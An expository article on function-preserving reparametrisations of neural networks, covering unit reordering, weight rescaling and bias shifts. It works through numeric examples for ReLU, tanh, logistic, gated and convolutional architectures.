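# Function-preserving reparametrisations of neural networks: rescaling weights and shifting thresholds

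## Weights, thresholds and networks that compute the same function

An artificial neural network computes an output, such as a label, from an input, such as the pixels of an image. The output also depends on the network's parameters, a list of numbers that training adjusts and that runs to billions of entries in large models. For nearly every network, other settings of the same parameters compute the same function, meaning that they give exactly the same output for every possible input. Many common designs have infinitely many such settings. A function-preserving reparametrisation is a change from one of these settings to another.

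The simplest function-preserving changes act on one small part of the network at a time. Rescaling multiplies the parameters leading into that part by some factor and divides those leading out of it by the same factor. Shifting adds a constant at one point and cancels its effect at the next. Whether these changes preserve the function depends on the architecture. Where they do, the function leaves some of the parameters undetermined, which raises the questions of how many are free and which quantities the function still determines. Another question is whether a conclusion drawn from a large weight or high threshold in a trained network would also hold for an equivalent network in which that weight is small or that threshold is low.

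Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen's *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces* (1990) with starting the search for transformations of the whole parameter space that leave every network's function unchanged. Hecht-Nielsen also asked whether the transformations then known were the only ones, as Reed and Marks recount in *Neural Smithing* (1999). The answer depends on the network's design, and mathematicians were still adding to it in late 2026.

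### Units, biases and thresholds

A network consists of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and applies an activation function σ to the sum. A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b therefore computes σ(z), where z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Four activation functions are common in the literature.

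| Activation function | Formula | Output at z = −2, 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Logistic (sigmoid) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 |
| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | −0.96, 0, 0.96 |
| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) | max(0, z) | 0, 0, 2 |

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s, uses the step function. In Rosenblatt's rule, which has a threshold instead of a bias, the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Moving the threshold to the other side of the inequality turns it into a bias with the opposite sign, b = −threshold. The chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives the example of a perceptron with two inputs, both weights equal to −2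 and a bias of 3, so its threshold is −3. If each input is either 0 or 1, the weighted sum is 0 when both are 0, −2 when one is 1, and −4 when both are 1. Only −4 does not exceed −3, so the unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, which is the logical function NAND.

Bias and threshold are thus the same parameter with opposite signs, so raising the bias lowers the threshold. This also holds for the other activation functions, which differ slightly in what happens at the threshold. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds −b, and then its output grows in proportion to the excess. A logistic unit's output rises smoothly and passes one half when the weighted sum reaches −b.

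All units in a layer receive the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. A unit's incoming weights multiply its inputs, and its outgoing weights multiply its output in the next layer. A layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each entry separately. Row j of W holds the incoming weights of unit j, and column j of the next layer's matrix holds its outgoing weights. A change to a hidden unit's incoming weights or bias can change the unit's output without changing the function the network computes, provided the next layer undoes the change.

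### From parameters to functions

A very small network is enough to see the redundancy. Take one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

y = 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 2) + 1

This network has seven parameters. The first hidden unit has incoming weight 1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2. The second has incoming weight 1, bias −2 and outgoing weight 3. The output bias is 1. The function is flat at height 1 up to x = −1, rises with slope 2 up to x = 2, and rises with slope 5 from there on. Two bend points, two slopes and one height describe it completely, so the network has two more parameters than are needed to describe the function.

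*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network of this shape and defines the general terms. For a fixed architecture, meaning a fixed number of layers and units, the parameter-to-function map (which the paper calls the realization map) assigns to each setting of the parameters the function that the network computes. The fibre of a function is the set of all settings that the map sends to it. In the example, the fibre has 7 − 5 = 2 dimensions near the given setting, so the parameters can move in two independent directions without changing the function. One direction rescales the first unit. Doubling its incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight gives 1·ReLU(2x + 2), which equals 2·ReLU(x + 1) for every x. Any positive factor works in place of 2, and the other direction rescales the second unit in the same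 way, with its own factor.

Fibres of the same architecture can differ in dimension. Grigsby and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the output, which makes no difference in the example above because the output there is always positive. They then choose other signs for the parameters, so that the first hidden unit is active only where the output ReLU gives zero and therefore does not affect the function. A bend point and a slope now determine the function, so the fibre has five dimensions within the seven-dimensional parameter space.

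The two cases illustrate a distinction that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) draws between universal symmetries and accidental equivalences. Doubling and halving is a universal symmetry because it preserves the function at every setting of a ReLU network's parameters. Changing the first unit's weights at will preserves the function only at settings where that unit happens to have no effect, so it is an accidental equivalence. Someone who knows only the architecture can rely on universal symmetries, but would have to inspect the parameter values to find accidental equivalences.

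### Reordering the units of a layer

Swapping units within a layer preserves the network's function for any activation function, as long as all units in the layer share it. If the two hidden units in the small network swap places, the first has incoming weight 1, bias −2 and outgoing weight 3, and the second has incoming weight 1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2. The parameter list changes, but the output is the same sum with its terms reordered. A unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights must move together. If only the incoming weights and biases swapped places, the network would compute 3·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 1, which is a different function.

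A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. If no two units are identical, each ordering is a different point in parameter space with the same function. Ten units give 3,628,800 orderings, and in a deep network the counts for the hidden layers multiply. If a unit uses tanh activation, flipping the signs of its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reed and Marks count 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings for ten tanh units.

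Reordering is discrete, whereas a scale factor or an added constant can usually take any value in a continuous range. Each continuous freedom reduces the number of dimensions the function determines by one, which is how the seven numbers in the example become five. Reordering only produces copies and leaves that number unchanged. The fibre in the example consists of two separate two-dimensional sheets, one for each order of the hidden units. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) write in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, in general, a ReLU layer of d units has d independent scale factors and d! orderings. They also proved that for ReLU networks no other suitably smooth transformation of the whole parameter space preserves the function.

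Researchers in the 1990s were interested in the copies because ignoring them could save work in training. Hecht-Nielsen showed that the symmetries divide the weight space of a tanh network into identical wedge-shaped regions, each containing a setting for every function the network can compute. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen derived simple equations for such regions in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993). A training method could in principle search only one wedge. Reed and Marks report one test in which this roughly halved the search time of simulated annealing (a randomised search method) on a tiny logical task. They saw little use for the restriction in gradient descent, the usual training method, which moves in small steps and gains nothing from the removal of distant copies.

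Reordering causes more trouble when someone compares or combines two networks weight by weight. Averaging the small network with its own reordered copy gives two identical hidden units with incoming weight 1, bias −0.5 and outgoing weight 2.5, so the average computes 5·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 1. At x = 0 the network and its reordered copy both output 3, but the average outputs 1. Methods for merging separately trained networks therefore try to match up the units first.

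A unit's position in its layer carries no information for anyone interpreting a network, but other function-preserving changes matter more. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) considers a network without activation functions, where one can mix the units of a hidden layer by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer. Shalizi argues that if nonlinear networks have a similar symmetry, unit 37 may represent a certain grandmother's face in one network while no single unit does so in an equivalent one. Shalizi offers this as a hunch, and an activation function rules out most such mixing.

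There is firmer evidence that the freedoms remaining in nonlinear networks can make comparisons between them misleading. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden layers by a standard measure, the table of similarities between a layer's responses to different inputs. Reordering the units does not change this table. However, rescaling units and adding redundant ones produced networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables.

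### The same everywhere, on some inputs, or nearly

So far "the same function" has meant the same output for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu, in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), call this the strictest form of symmetry, and most theorems concern it. Requiring equal outputs only on a restricted set of inputs leaves more freedom to change the parameters. For example, the NAND perceptron still computes NAND on inputs of 0 and 1 if its bias is 2.5 instead of 3. But on the input (0.7, 0.7), it outputs 1 with bias 3 and 0 with bias 2.5. The two versions are equivalent only if such inputs cannot occur, which is why Deng and colleagues include the input domain in their definition of functional equivalence.

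The parameters can have a great deal of freedom when a network's outputs must stay the same only on a finite dataset. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) call the set of all parameter settings with the same outputs on a given dataset the empirical fibre. If some input is zero on every example, the weights on it can take any value. If a ReLU unit is off for certain examples, its incoming weights can also change in ways that alter its weighted input only on those examples, provided that the unit stays off for them.

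Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and examined 10,000 of the training images. In the second and third hidden layers, between 16 and 64 per cent of the dimensions of a layer's parameter space were directions in which a small enough change left the outputs on all these images unchanged. Two settings from the same empirical fibre can still give different outputs on other images.

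The requirement weakens again if the outputs need only be close. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) tested how much this helps to shrink a language model's stored file by choosing an equivalent setting that compresses better. For SmolLM2-135M, a small model whose compressed file takes up about 208 million bytes, a search over exact reparametrisations saved 14,416 bytes. Allowing small changes in the model's predictions saved up to 43.4 million bytes, or 21 per cent. The largest saving raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 3.9 per cent on one test. Because these larger savings depend on changing the function, they are little evidence of how many settings compute exactly the same one.

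A reparametrisation that preserves a network's function exactly in real arithmetic may not do so on a computer, which stores each weight with a limited number of digits and rounds as it adds. For example, reordering units can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result. Koike-Akino therefore tests each candidate after storage and counts it as strictly exact only if the sampled outputs do not differ at all. The scale factors in that search are powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the rescaling causes no rounding error within the range of the number format.

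## Rescaling a unit's weights

The doubling and halving in the previous section's small network works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor λ. If z = w·x + b is the unit's weighted input, then

ReLU(λz) = max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) = λ·ReLU(z),

because multiplying z by a positive number never changes its sign. Multiplying both sides by the outgoing weight a and dividing by λ gives

a·ReLU(λ(w·x + b))/λ = a·ReLU(w·x + b).

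The left-hand side is a unit with incoming weights λw, bias λb and outgoing weight a/λ. *Path-SGD* (2015) proposes a training method that is invariant to this rescaling. It uses the name "non-negative homogeneity" for the ReLU property that lets the rescaling preserve the network's function.

A ReLU unit with incoming weights (2, −1), bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 has a weighted input of 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 on the input (1, 1), so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the next layer. Rescaling by λ = 4 gives incoming weights (8, −4), bias 4 and outgoing weight 0.75. The weighted input is now 8, but the contribution is still 0.75 × 8 = 6. On the input (−1, 1), rescaling changes the weighted input from −2 to −8. Both values are negative, so the unit contributes nothing in either case.

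The bias has to change along with the weights. If it had stayed at 1, the weighted input on (1, 1) would have been 5 and the contribution 3.75. Rescaling moves the threshold from −1 to −4, but the unit still switches on for the same inputs, since 8x₁ − 4x₂ exceeds −4 exactly when 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds −1. We therefore learn little from a threshold's value without comparing it with the size of the unit's weights.

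The factor must be positive. A negative factor does not work, because ReLU(−2) is 0 while −ReLU(2) is −2. A factor of zero would make the unit's output always zero, and the next layer could not undo that. If a unit feeds several others, every outgoing weight must be compensated. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that this rescaling preserves the function of any ReLU network whose connections form no loops, provided that each connection has its own independent weight and the network has no normalisation layers.

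### One factor for every hidden unit

Each hidden unit in a deep network has its own factor, independent of the others. The network's inputs and outputs have no such factors, because rescaling them would change the function. A weight between two hidden units is an outgoing weight of one and an incoming weight of the other, so both factors affect it. If unit k feeds unit j, rescaling multiplies the weight between them by λⱼ/λₖ and the bias of unit j by λⱼ.

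A chain of two hidden units shows the rule at work:

y = 3·ReLU(2·ReLU(x + 1) − 3)

At x = 2 the first unit outputs 3, the second also outputs 3, and y = 9. With a factor of 2 for the first unit and 10 for the second, the weight between them goes from 2 to 2 × 10/2 = 10, and the network becomes

y = 0.3·ReLU(10·ReLU(2x + 2) − 30).

At x = 2 the units now output 6 and 30, and y is still 9.

For whole layers it is easier to write this with matrices. Let Dₗ be the diagonal matrix with the factors of layer l on its diagonal. In the form that Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give, rescaling replaces

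Wₗ by Dₗ Wₗ Dₗ₋₁⁻¹ and bₗ by Dₗ bₗ,

where the matrices for the input and output layers are the identity. Multiplying by Dₗ on the left scales the incoming weights of layer l, and multiplying by Dₗ₋₁⁻¹ on the right scales the outgoing weights of the layer before.

Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, prove layer by layer that the function stays the same. Suppose that rescaling has turned the output h of layer l − 1 into Dₗ₋₁h. The next layer then computes

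σ(Dₗ Wₗ Dₗ₋₁⁻¹ Dₗ₋₁ h + Dₗ bₗ) = σ(Dₗ(Wₗ h + bₗ)) = Dₗ σ(Wₗ h + bₗ),

which is its old output multiplied by Dₗ. The supposition holds for the network's input, where the matrix is the identity, so it holds for every layer after it. At the output the matrix is the identity again, and the network returns what it did before.

Two rescalings in a row have the same effect as one whose factors are the products of theirs, and their order doesn't matter. Rescaling by the reciprocal factors undoes a rescaling. The rescalings therefore form a commutative group, with one positive number for each hidden unit. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes this group by diagonal matrices that act on the list of all the network's parameters. The matrix for one unit has diagonal entries λ for its incoming weights and bias, 1/λ for its outgoing weights, and 1 for all other parameters. Since every diagonal entry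 is positive, no rescaling can change the sign of a weight or make a zero weight nonzero.

Rescaling accounts for only some of the ways to change a network's parameters without changing its outputs on a dataset. Lanzillotta and Hofmann counted the directions in parameter space along which very small steps leave those outputs unchanged. In three ReLU networks with 64 units per layer, they found between 3,221 and 3,824 such directions, of which 192 came from rescaling, one for each hidden unit. In a leaky ReLU network of the same width, rescaling accounted for 192 of 1,211. The rescaling directions preserve the function on every input, but most of the others depend on the dataset.

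### Rescaling a whole layer

An older version of the idea uses a single factor for each layer. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) pointed it out in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* as a possible difficulty in training ReLU networks. They divide all the weights of layer i by a number αᵢ and the biases of that layer by the product α₁α₂…αᵢ. This divides the network's output by the product of all the α's, so the function stays the same if that product is 1.

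The biases must be scaled by the running product because each layer receives inputs that all the earlier layers have already rescaled. Doubling the first layer's weight in the chain above, halving the last layer's and leaving the middle weight at 2 makes the first unit output 6 at x = 2, so the middle unit receives 12 instead of 6. Its bias must then change from −3 to −6, which gives an output of 1.5 × 6 = 9. If the bias stayed at −3, the output would be 13.5. Changing the weights of one layer can therefore require new biases in later layers whose own weights have not changed.

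Rescaling every unit in a layer by the same factor is a special case of the matrix rule, in which each Dₗ is a multiple of the identity. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units each then has three factors, rather than the 192 it has when every unit gets its own.

### Activations of other degrees

ReLU is not the only activation function that allows rescaling. Zhao and colleagues treat the general case, in which an activation function is positively homogeneous of degree p if

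σ(λz) = λᵖ·σ(z) for every λ > 0 and every z.

The unit's output is then multiplied by λᵖ, so the outgoing weights must be divided by λᵖ. The table shows the effect of rescaling by λ = 4 for the unit from the first example, which has weighted input 2 and outgoing weight 3.

| Activation function | Degree | Output before (z = 2) | Output after (z = 8) | New outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
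| Leaky ReLU | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Squared ReLU, max(0, z)² | 2 | 4 | 64 | 3/16 = 0.1875 |
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of z, such as 0.1z, when z is negative. Both of its branches are straight lines through zero, so it rescales exactly as ReLU does. For squared ReLU, the outgoing weights must be divided by λ², so a weight from unit k to unit j is multiplied by λⱼ/λₖ².

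A step unit's output depends only on whether its weighted input plus bias is positive, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by the same positive number doesn't change the output, and the next layer needs no adjustment. The NAND perceptron with weights −2 and −2 and bias 3 computes the same function with weights −20 and −20 and bias 30.

In *Reducing Parameter Space for Neural Network Training*, Qin, Zhou and Xiu (2018) rescale each unit's incoming weights to length 1 in ReLU and step networks, without changing the network's function. The weights (2, −1), for example, have length √5, or about 2.24. Dividing the weights and bias by this length gives weights of about (0.89, −0.45) and a bias of 0.45. The outgoing weight increases from 3 to 6.71 for a ReLU unit and stays at 3 for a step unit.

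Thresholds are easier to interpret in this form because a weighted sum with weights of length 1 cannot exceed the length of the input in absolute value. If no input is longer than R, a first-layer unit with a threshold above R never switches on, and one with a threshold below −R never switches off. Qin and colleagues show that, on such inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs only thresholds between −R and R. Eliminating thresholds outside that range can change the number of units, so this step goes beyond rescaling.

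### Why logistic, tanh and GELU units do not rescale

Setting z to 1 and then to −1 in the definition of homogeneity shows that σ(λ) and σ(−λ) are each a constant multiple of λᵖ. A bounded function could therefore only have degree zero, which would make it constant on each side of zero, like a step. The logistic function and tanh are bounded but flatten out gradually, so they are not homogeneous. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) calls bounded activation functions like these "saturating".

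We can also show the failure directly by looking for a number c with σ(λz) = c·σ(z) for every z. For the logistic function, z = 0 gives 0.5 = c × 0.5, so c = 1. But then σ(λz) would equal σ(z) everywhere, which is false for a strictly increasing function when λ ≠ 1. For tanh with λ = 4, the ratio tanh(4z)/tanh(z) is 1.31 at z = 1 and 1.04 at z = 2, so no single outgoing weight can compensate at both inputs. A tanh unit does allow the factor −1, the sign flip described earlier.

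GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, comes closer. It multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below z. When z is large, that probability is almost 1, so GELU is almost the same as ReLU. The two differ more near zero. GELU(1) is 0.84, while GELU(4)/4 is 1.00, so rescaling by 4 would raise the unit's contribution at z = 1 by about a fifth. Rescaling changes the function very little if a GELU unit receives only large positive or large negative inputs, but it is not an exact symmetry.

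### Convolutions and recurrent networks

So far we have treated each weight as a separate parameter. Many architectures use the same weight in several places. A rescaling is then possible only if it multiplies all the copies by the same factor.

A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small set of weights called a filter across the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of units that have the same weights and bias but receive input from different patches of the image. Because the units in a channel share their weights, they must also share one rescaling factor, which can be chosen separately for each channel. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 units but only 64 factors.

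Stock and colleagues rearrange the filters of two successive layers into matrices, rescale these as before, and then turn them back into filters. This works for any stride and any padding at the image's edge. It also works with a max-pooling layer between the two, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, because max(λu, λv) = λ·max(u, v) for positive λ. Lanzillotta and Hofmann note that average pooling also commutes with positive scaling.

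A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, and the hidden units' outputs from one step are among their inputs at the next. Each unit j must therefore have the same factor λⱼ at every step, because otherwise the weight between two units would need different values at different times. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that the possible unit-by-unit rescalings of a ReLU recurrent network are exactly those that multiply the recurrent weight from unit k to unit j by λⱼ/λₖ, with matching changes to the input and output weights. The recurrent matrix W becomes DWD⁻¹, where D is the diagonal matrix of the units' factors.

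If two units have factors of 2 and 10, rescaling multiplies the weight from the first to the second by 5 and divides the weight in the other direction by 5. The weight from a unit to itself does not change, because the unit's factor cancels. The eigenvalues of W also stay the same for any D. They govern how repeated multiplication by W makes signals grow or fade, so rescaling cannot change whether W amplifies signals over long sequences, even though each unit still has a free factor.

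### Residual connections

A residual connection, or shortcut, adds the input h of a block of layers to the layers' output F(h), so the block computes h + F(h). In the most common design, the shortcut has no weights and passes h on unchanged. If a channel of h is multiplied by λ, the same channel of F(h) must also be multiplied by λ for the sum to be a rescaled version of the old one. This requires dividing the weights from that channel in the first layer of F by λ and multiplying the weights into that channel in the last layer by λ.

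The sum in each block must have the same factor as the block's input, so a chain of such blocks has a single factor per channel for the signal along the shortcuts. Hidden units inside each block keep their own factors because the shortcut goes around them.

In some designs, the shortcut has a trainable matrix. The factors before and after a block can then differ, because the shortcut's weights can absorb the ratio between them. The outputs of the block's last layer and the shortcut must still be scaled by the same factor, because they are added together. Stock and colleagues use such shortcuts in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network. Their method does not handle shortcuts without weights, which they say the deeper ResNet-50 needs to train well.

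That is a limit of their method and does not mean the freedom to rescale disappears. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends its results on rescaling to networks with shortcuts by treating a shortcut as a unit that outputs its input. Such a unit is homogeneous of degree 1, like ReLU. An unweighted shortcut only removes the ability to choose its incoming and outgoing factors separately.

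### Gated units

Many recent language models replace the ordinary hidden layer by a gated one, often of a type called SwiGLU. Each hidden channel computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, a gate g and an "up" value u, and combines them as

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × logistic(g).

A "down" matrix then carries the result to the next part of the network. SiLU has much the same shape as GELU and is not homogeneous either, but a SwiGLU layer still has scale freedom.

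But the up value enters the product without an activation function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplies a channel's up weights by c, divides its down weights by c, and leaves the gate unchanged. If g = 1, u = 2 and the down weight is 3, the channel contributes 0.731 × 2 × 3 = 4.39. With c = 4, the up value becomes 8 and the down weight 0.75, which gives the same contribution. Kim considers positive values of c, but a negative c would also work because u is a plain weighted sum.

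Scaling the gate by 4 instead would multiply SiLU(g) by 5.37 at g = 1 and by 4.54 at g = 2, so no change to the down weight could cancel it on all inputs. A SwiGLU layer therefore has one free factor per hidden channel, like a ReLU layer, but the factor applies to the up and down matrices. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, accordingly puts ReLU and SwiGLU rescaling in the same class when designing a training method that accounts for such freedoms. With a ReLU in the gate, each channel would have two free factors, one for the gate and one for the up value, and the down weights would have to be divided by their product.

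Rescaling a SwiGLU channel's gate weights generally changes the function in a way that rescaling its other weights cannot undo. Its up weights, however, can be multiplied by any nonzero constant without changing the function, as long as its down weights are divided by the same constant. A difference in size between two channels' up weights may therefore reflect only an arbitrary choice of scale.

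### Exactness on a computer

Most scale factors cause rounding errors on a computer, but powers of two cause none as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. The 16-bit format FP16, for example, cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Rescaling a unit that outputs 100 by 1,024, a power of two, would raise its output to 102,400 and cause an overflow.

The errors are usually small. Stock and colleagues checked that a randomly initialised ResNet-18 gave the same probabilities before and after their rescaling. Kim tested exact reparametrisations of trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and compared the outputs before drawing conclusions from the rescaled weights. Kim switched off TF32, a fast format that keeps fewer digits during matrix multiplication, because it can add further differences. Fused kernels, which carry out several operations in one routine, can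 also add differences.

No label changed in any of Kim's classification tests. In the tests of models that generate text, only rescaling attention weights in one layer of GPT-2-large changed any predictions. It flipped 0.0492 per cent of next-token predictions, or about one in 2,000. Such a flip only requires two candidate tokens to have almost equal scores.

When a ReLU unit is near its threshold, a tiny rounding error changes its output only slightly. But if a step unit's weighted input is almost exactly zero, rounding can push it across the threshold and change the output from 0 to 1, even though the rescaling would have no effect in exact arithmetic.

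## Shifting activations and thresholds

A ReLU unit that outputs zero on some input still outputs zero there after rescaling. A shift moves the zero itself. Suppose that a unit outputs h and we replace this by h′ = (h − s)/r, where s is any constant and r is any constant except zero. A unit in the next layer receives h through a weight w and adds a bias b. Because h = r·h′ + s, its weighted input is

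w·h + b = (r·w)·h′ + (b + w·s).

To keep the function the same, the outgoing weight w must become r·w and the next bias b must be b + w·s. If several units of a layer shift at once, add the w·s term of each to that bias. In a pure shift, where r = 1, only the biases change.

In *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, Ollivier (2015) looks for training methods whose results do not depend on the choice of s and r. Ollivier points out that a weight of zero stays zero whatever s and r are, but a bias of zero usually does not. The bias changes whenever there is a shift in the activation of a unit that feeds into the bias's unit through a nonzero weight. The size of a bias therefore means little unless we know where the incoming activations have their zero.

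### Recentred and relabelled inputs

The rule is easiest to apply to the network's inputs, which do not pass through an activation function first. Take a ReLU unit that receives a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, with weight 0.5 and bias −40, so it switches on above 80 °F. Celsius is (Fahrenheit − 32)/1.8, so s = 32 and r = 1.8. The weight becomes 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the bias becomes −40 + 0.5 × 32 = −24. The unit now switches on above 24/0.9 ≈ 26.7 °C, which is 80 °F.

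Subtracting each input's average, a common step in preparing data, is the case r = 1. Each first-layer bias then increases by the sum of the unit's weights, each multiplied by the average of its input.

Convolutional layers need one more adjustment if they pad the edge of the image with zeros. Rescaling doesn't change these zeros, but after a shift the padding must become −s/r. For example, a filter with three weights of 1 and no bias gives 0 + 12 + 11 = 23 at the edge of a row of pixels. If we subtract 10 from every pixel and add 30 to the bias, but still pad with zero, the result is 0 + 2 + 1 + 30 = 33. To get 23 again, the padding must be −10.

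Swapping the labels 0 and 1 means replacing h by 1 − h, which is the rule with s = 1 and r = −1. Each weight changes sign, and the sum of the old weights is added to the bias. The NAND perceptron from the first section has weights −2 and −2 and bias 3. With swapped inputs it has weights 2 and 2 and bias 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so it computes OR of the swapped inputs. This is the same as NAND of the original inputs, because at least one swapped input is 1 exactly when the original inputs are not both 1.

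Relabelling inputs from {0, 1} to {−1, 1} replaces h by 2h − 1, so s = r = ½. This halves the weights and adds half their old sum to the bias. The NAND perceptron then has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1. When both inputs are −1, its weighted input, including the bias, is 3; when they differ, it is 1; and when both are 1, it is −1. The perceptron therefore still outputs 0 only in the last case. Such relabellings preserve what the network computes, but Ollivier shows that they can affect how fast it learns.

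### From a logistic network to a tanh network

The same relabelling converts a whole network of logistic units into a network of tanh units. The two functions are related by

tanh(z/2) = 2·logistic(z) − 1.

If every logistic unit's output h becomes 2h − 1, two things happen to a unit with incoming weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b. The relabelling of its inputs halves the weights and raises the bias to b + ½(w₁ + … + wₙ). The unit must also output tanh(z/2), so we halve all these numbers again. This gives Ollivier's formulas:

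new weights wᵢ/4, new bias b/2 + ¼(w₁ + … + wₙ).

They apply to a unit whose inputs have all been relabelled. If the network's own inputs keep their old values, the first layer needs only the second halving. An output unit without an activation function needs only the first step. For a chain of two hidden units, the conversion is

6·logistic(4·logistic(2x) − 1) + 1 = 3·tanh(tanh(x) + 0.5) + 4.

At x = 1 the logistic units output 0.88 and 0.93, and the tanh units output 0.76 and 0.85. Both networks output 6.55.

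The second hidden unit's bias has changed from −1 to 0.5, so its threshold has changed sign. This happened because the first unit's output used to lie between 0 and 1 and is now centred on zero. Someone who read a positive threshold as a sign that the unit is normally inactive would draw the opposite conclusion from the equivalent tanh network.

### When the activation function must stay the same

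The conversion preserves the network's function but replaces the logistic units with tanh units, so the result is a different architecture, and a fibre contains only settings of the same architecture. Shifting a hidden unit usually has this effect, because the unit's new output (σ(z) − s)/r is in general a different activation function of the same weighted input. The shift is a freedom of the original architecture only if the old σ can produce that output with new incoming weights and a new bias.

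Changing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias cannot raise its output by 1 for every input. ReLU(z) + 1 is never below 1, whereas ReLU(αz + β) is zero on a half-line of z if α is not zero.

To find out which activation functions have any continuous freedom, consider one unit with one input, which contributes

a·σ(wx + b) + c

to the next layer, where c is that layer's bias. Suppose that a, w, b and c move smoothly while the contribution stays the same for every x. Write ȧ, ẇ, ḃ and ċ for their rates of change. The rate of change of the whole expression must be zero:

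ȧ·σ(z) + a·σ′(z)·(ẇx + ḃ) + ċ = 0, where z = wx + b.

If w and a are not zero, we can replace x by (z − b)/w and divide by a. This gives

(αz + β)·σ′(z) + κ·σ(z) + γ = 0,

with α = ẇ/w, β = ḃ − bẇ/w, κ = ȧ/a and γ = ċ/a. The activation function must satisfy this equation for some α, β, κ and γ that are not all zero.

If α = 0, the equation relates the slope of σ to its value, and the solutions are exponentials plus a constant, or straight lines if κ is also zero. If α is not zero, αz + β vanishes at z = −β/α, and the solutions are powers of the distance from that point, plus a constant, or logarithms of that distance if κ = 0. ReLU is a power of degree 1 with a coefficient of zero on the negative side. Apart from constants and straight lines, the only solutions are therefore powers, exponentials and logarithms, and each kind allows a different reparametrisation.

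| Activation function | Change to the unit's incoming parameters | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Power, zᵖ for z > 0 | Multiply w and b by λ | Divide a by λᵖ |
| Exponential, e^(kz) | Add δ to b | Divide a by e^(kδ) |
| Logarithm, ln z for z > 0 | Multiply w and b by λ | Subtract a·ln λ from c |
| Linear, z | Add δ to b | Subtract a·δ from c |

For an exponential unit, changing the bias has the same effect as rescaling the outgoing weight. For example, 3·e^(2x + 1) equals 8.15·e^(2x) for every x, so a bias of 1 can be removed by raising the outgoing weight from 3 to 8.15. The function therefore doesn't determine the unit's threshold. For a logarithmic unit, rescaling the incoming weights and bias together shifts the output by a constant, which the next bias can cancel. For example, 3·ln(4(x + 1)) = 3·ln(x + 1) + 4.16. A linear unit allows rescaling as well as the shift in the table.

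The logistic function allows no continuous reparametrisation of a single unit. As z → −∞, σ(z), σ′(z) and z·σ′(z) all approach zero, so the equation requires γ = 0. As z → +∞, σ(z) approaches 1 and the slope terms vanish again, so κ = 0. This leaves (αz + β)·σ′(z) = 0, and since the slope is never zero, α and β must be zero too. The same argument works for tanh. For GELU and SiLU, the limits at both ends rule out everything except ordinary rescaling, which the previous section showed these functions do not allow. A single unit with any of these four activation functions therefore has no continuous reparametrisation, and its bias cannot be moved into the next layer's bias or the outgoing weight.

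### Whole networks and noisy measurements

In a network, one unit could in principle change while others compensate. DiMattina and Zhang studied this possibility in 2010 for networks with one hidden layer. They wanted to know whether measurements of a biological neural circuit's inputs and outputs can reveal the strengths of its connections. They proved that gradual changes to the parameters can preserve the function only if the hidden units' activation functions are powers, exponentials or logarithms. These functions also approximate the responses of some real neurons.

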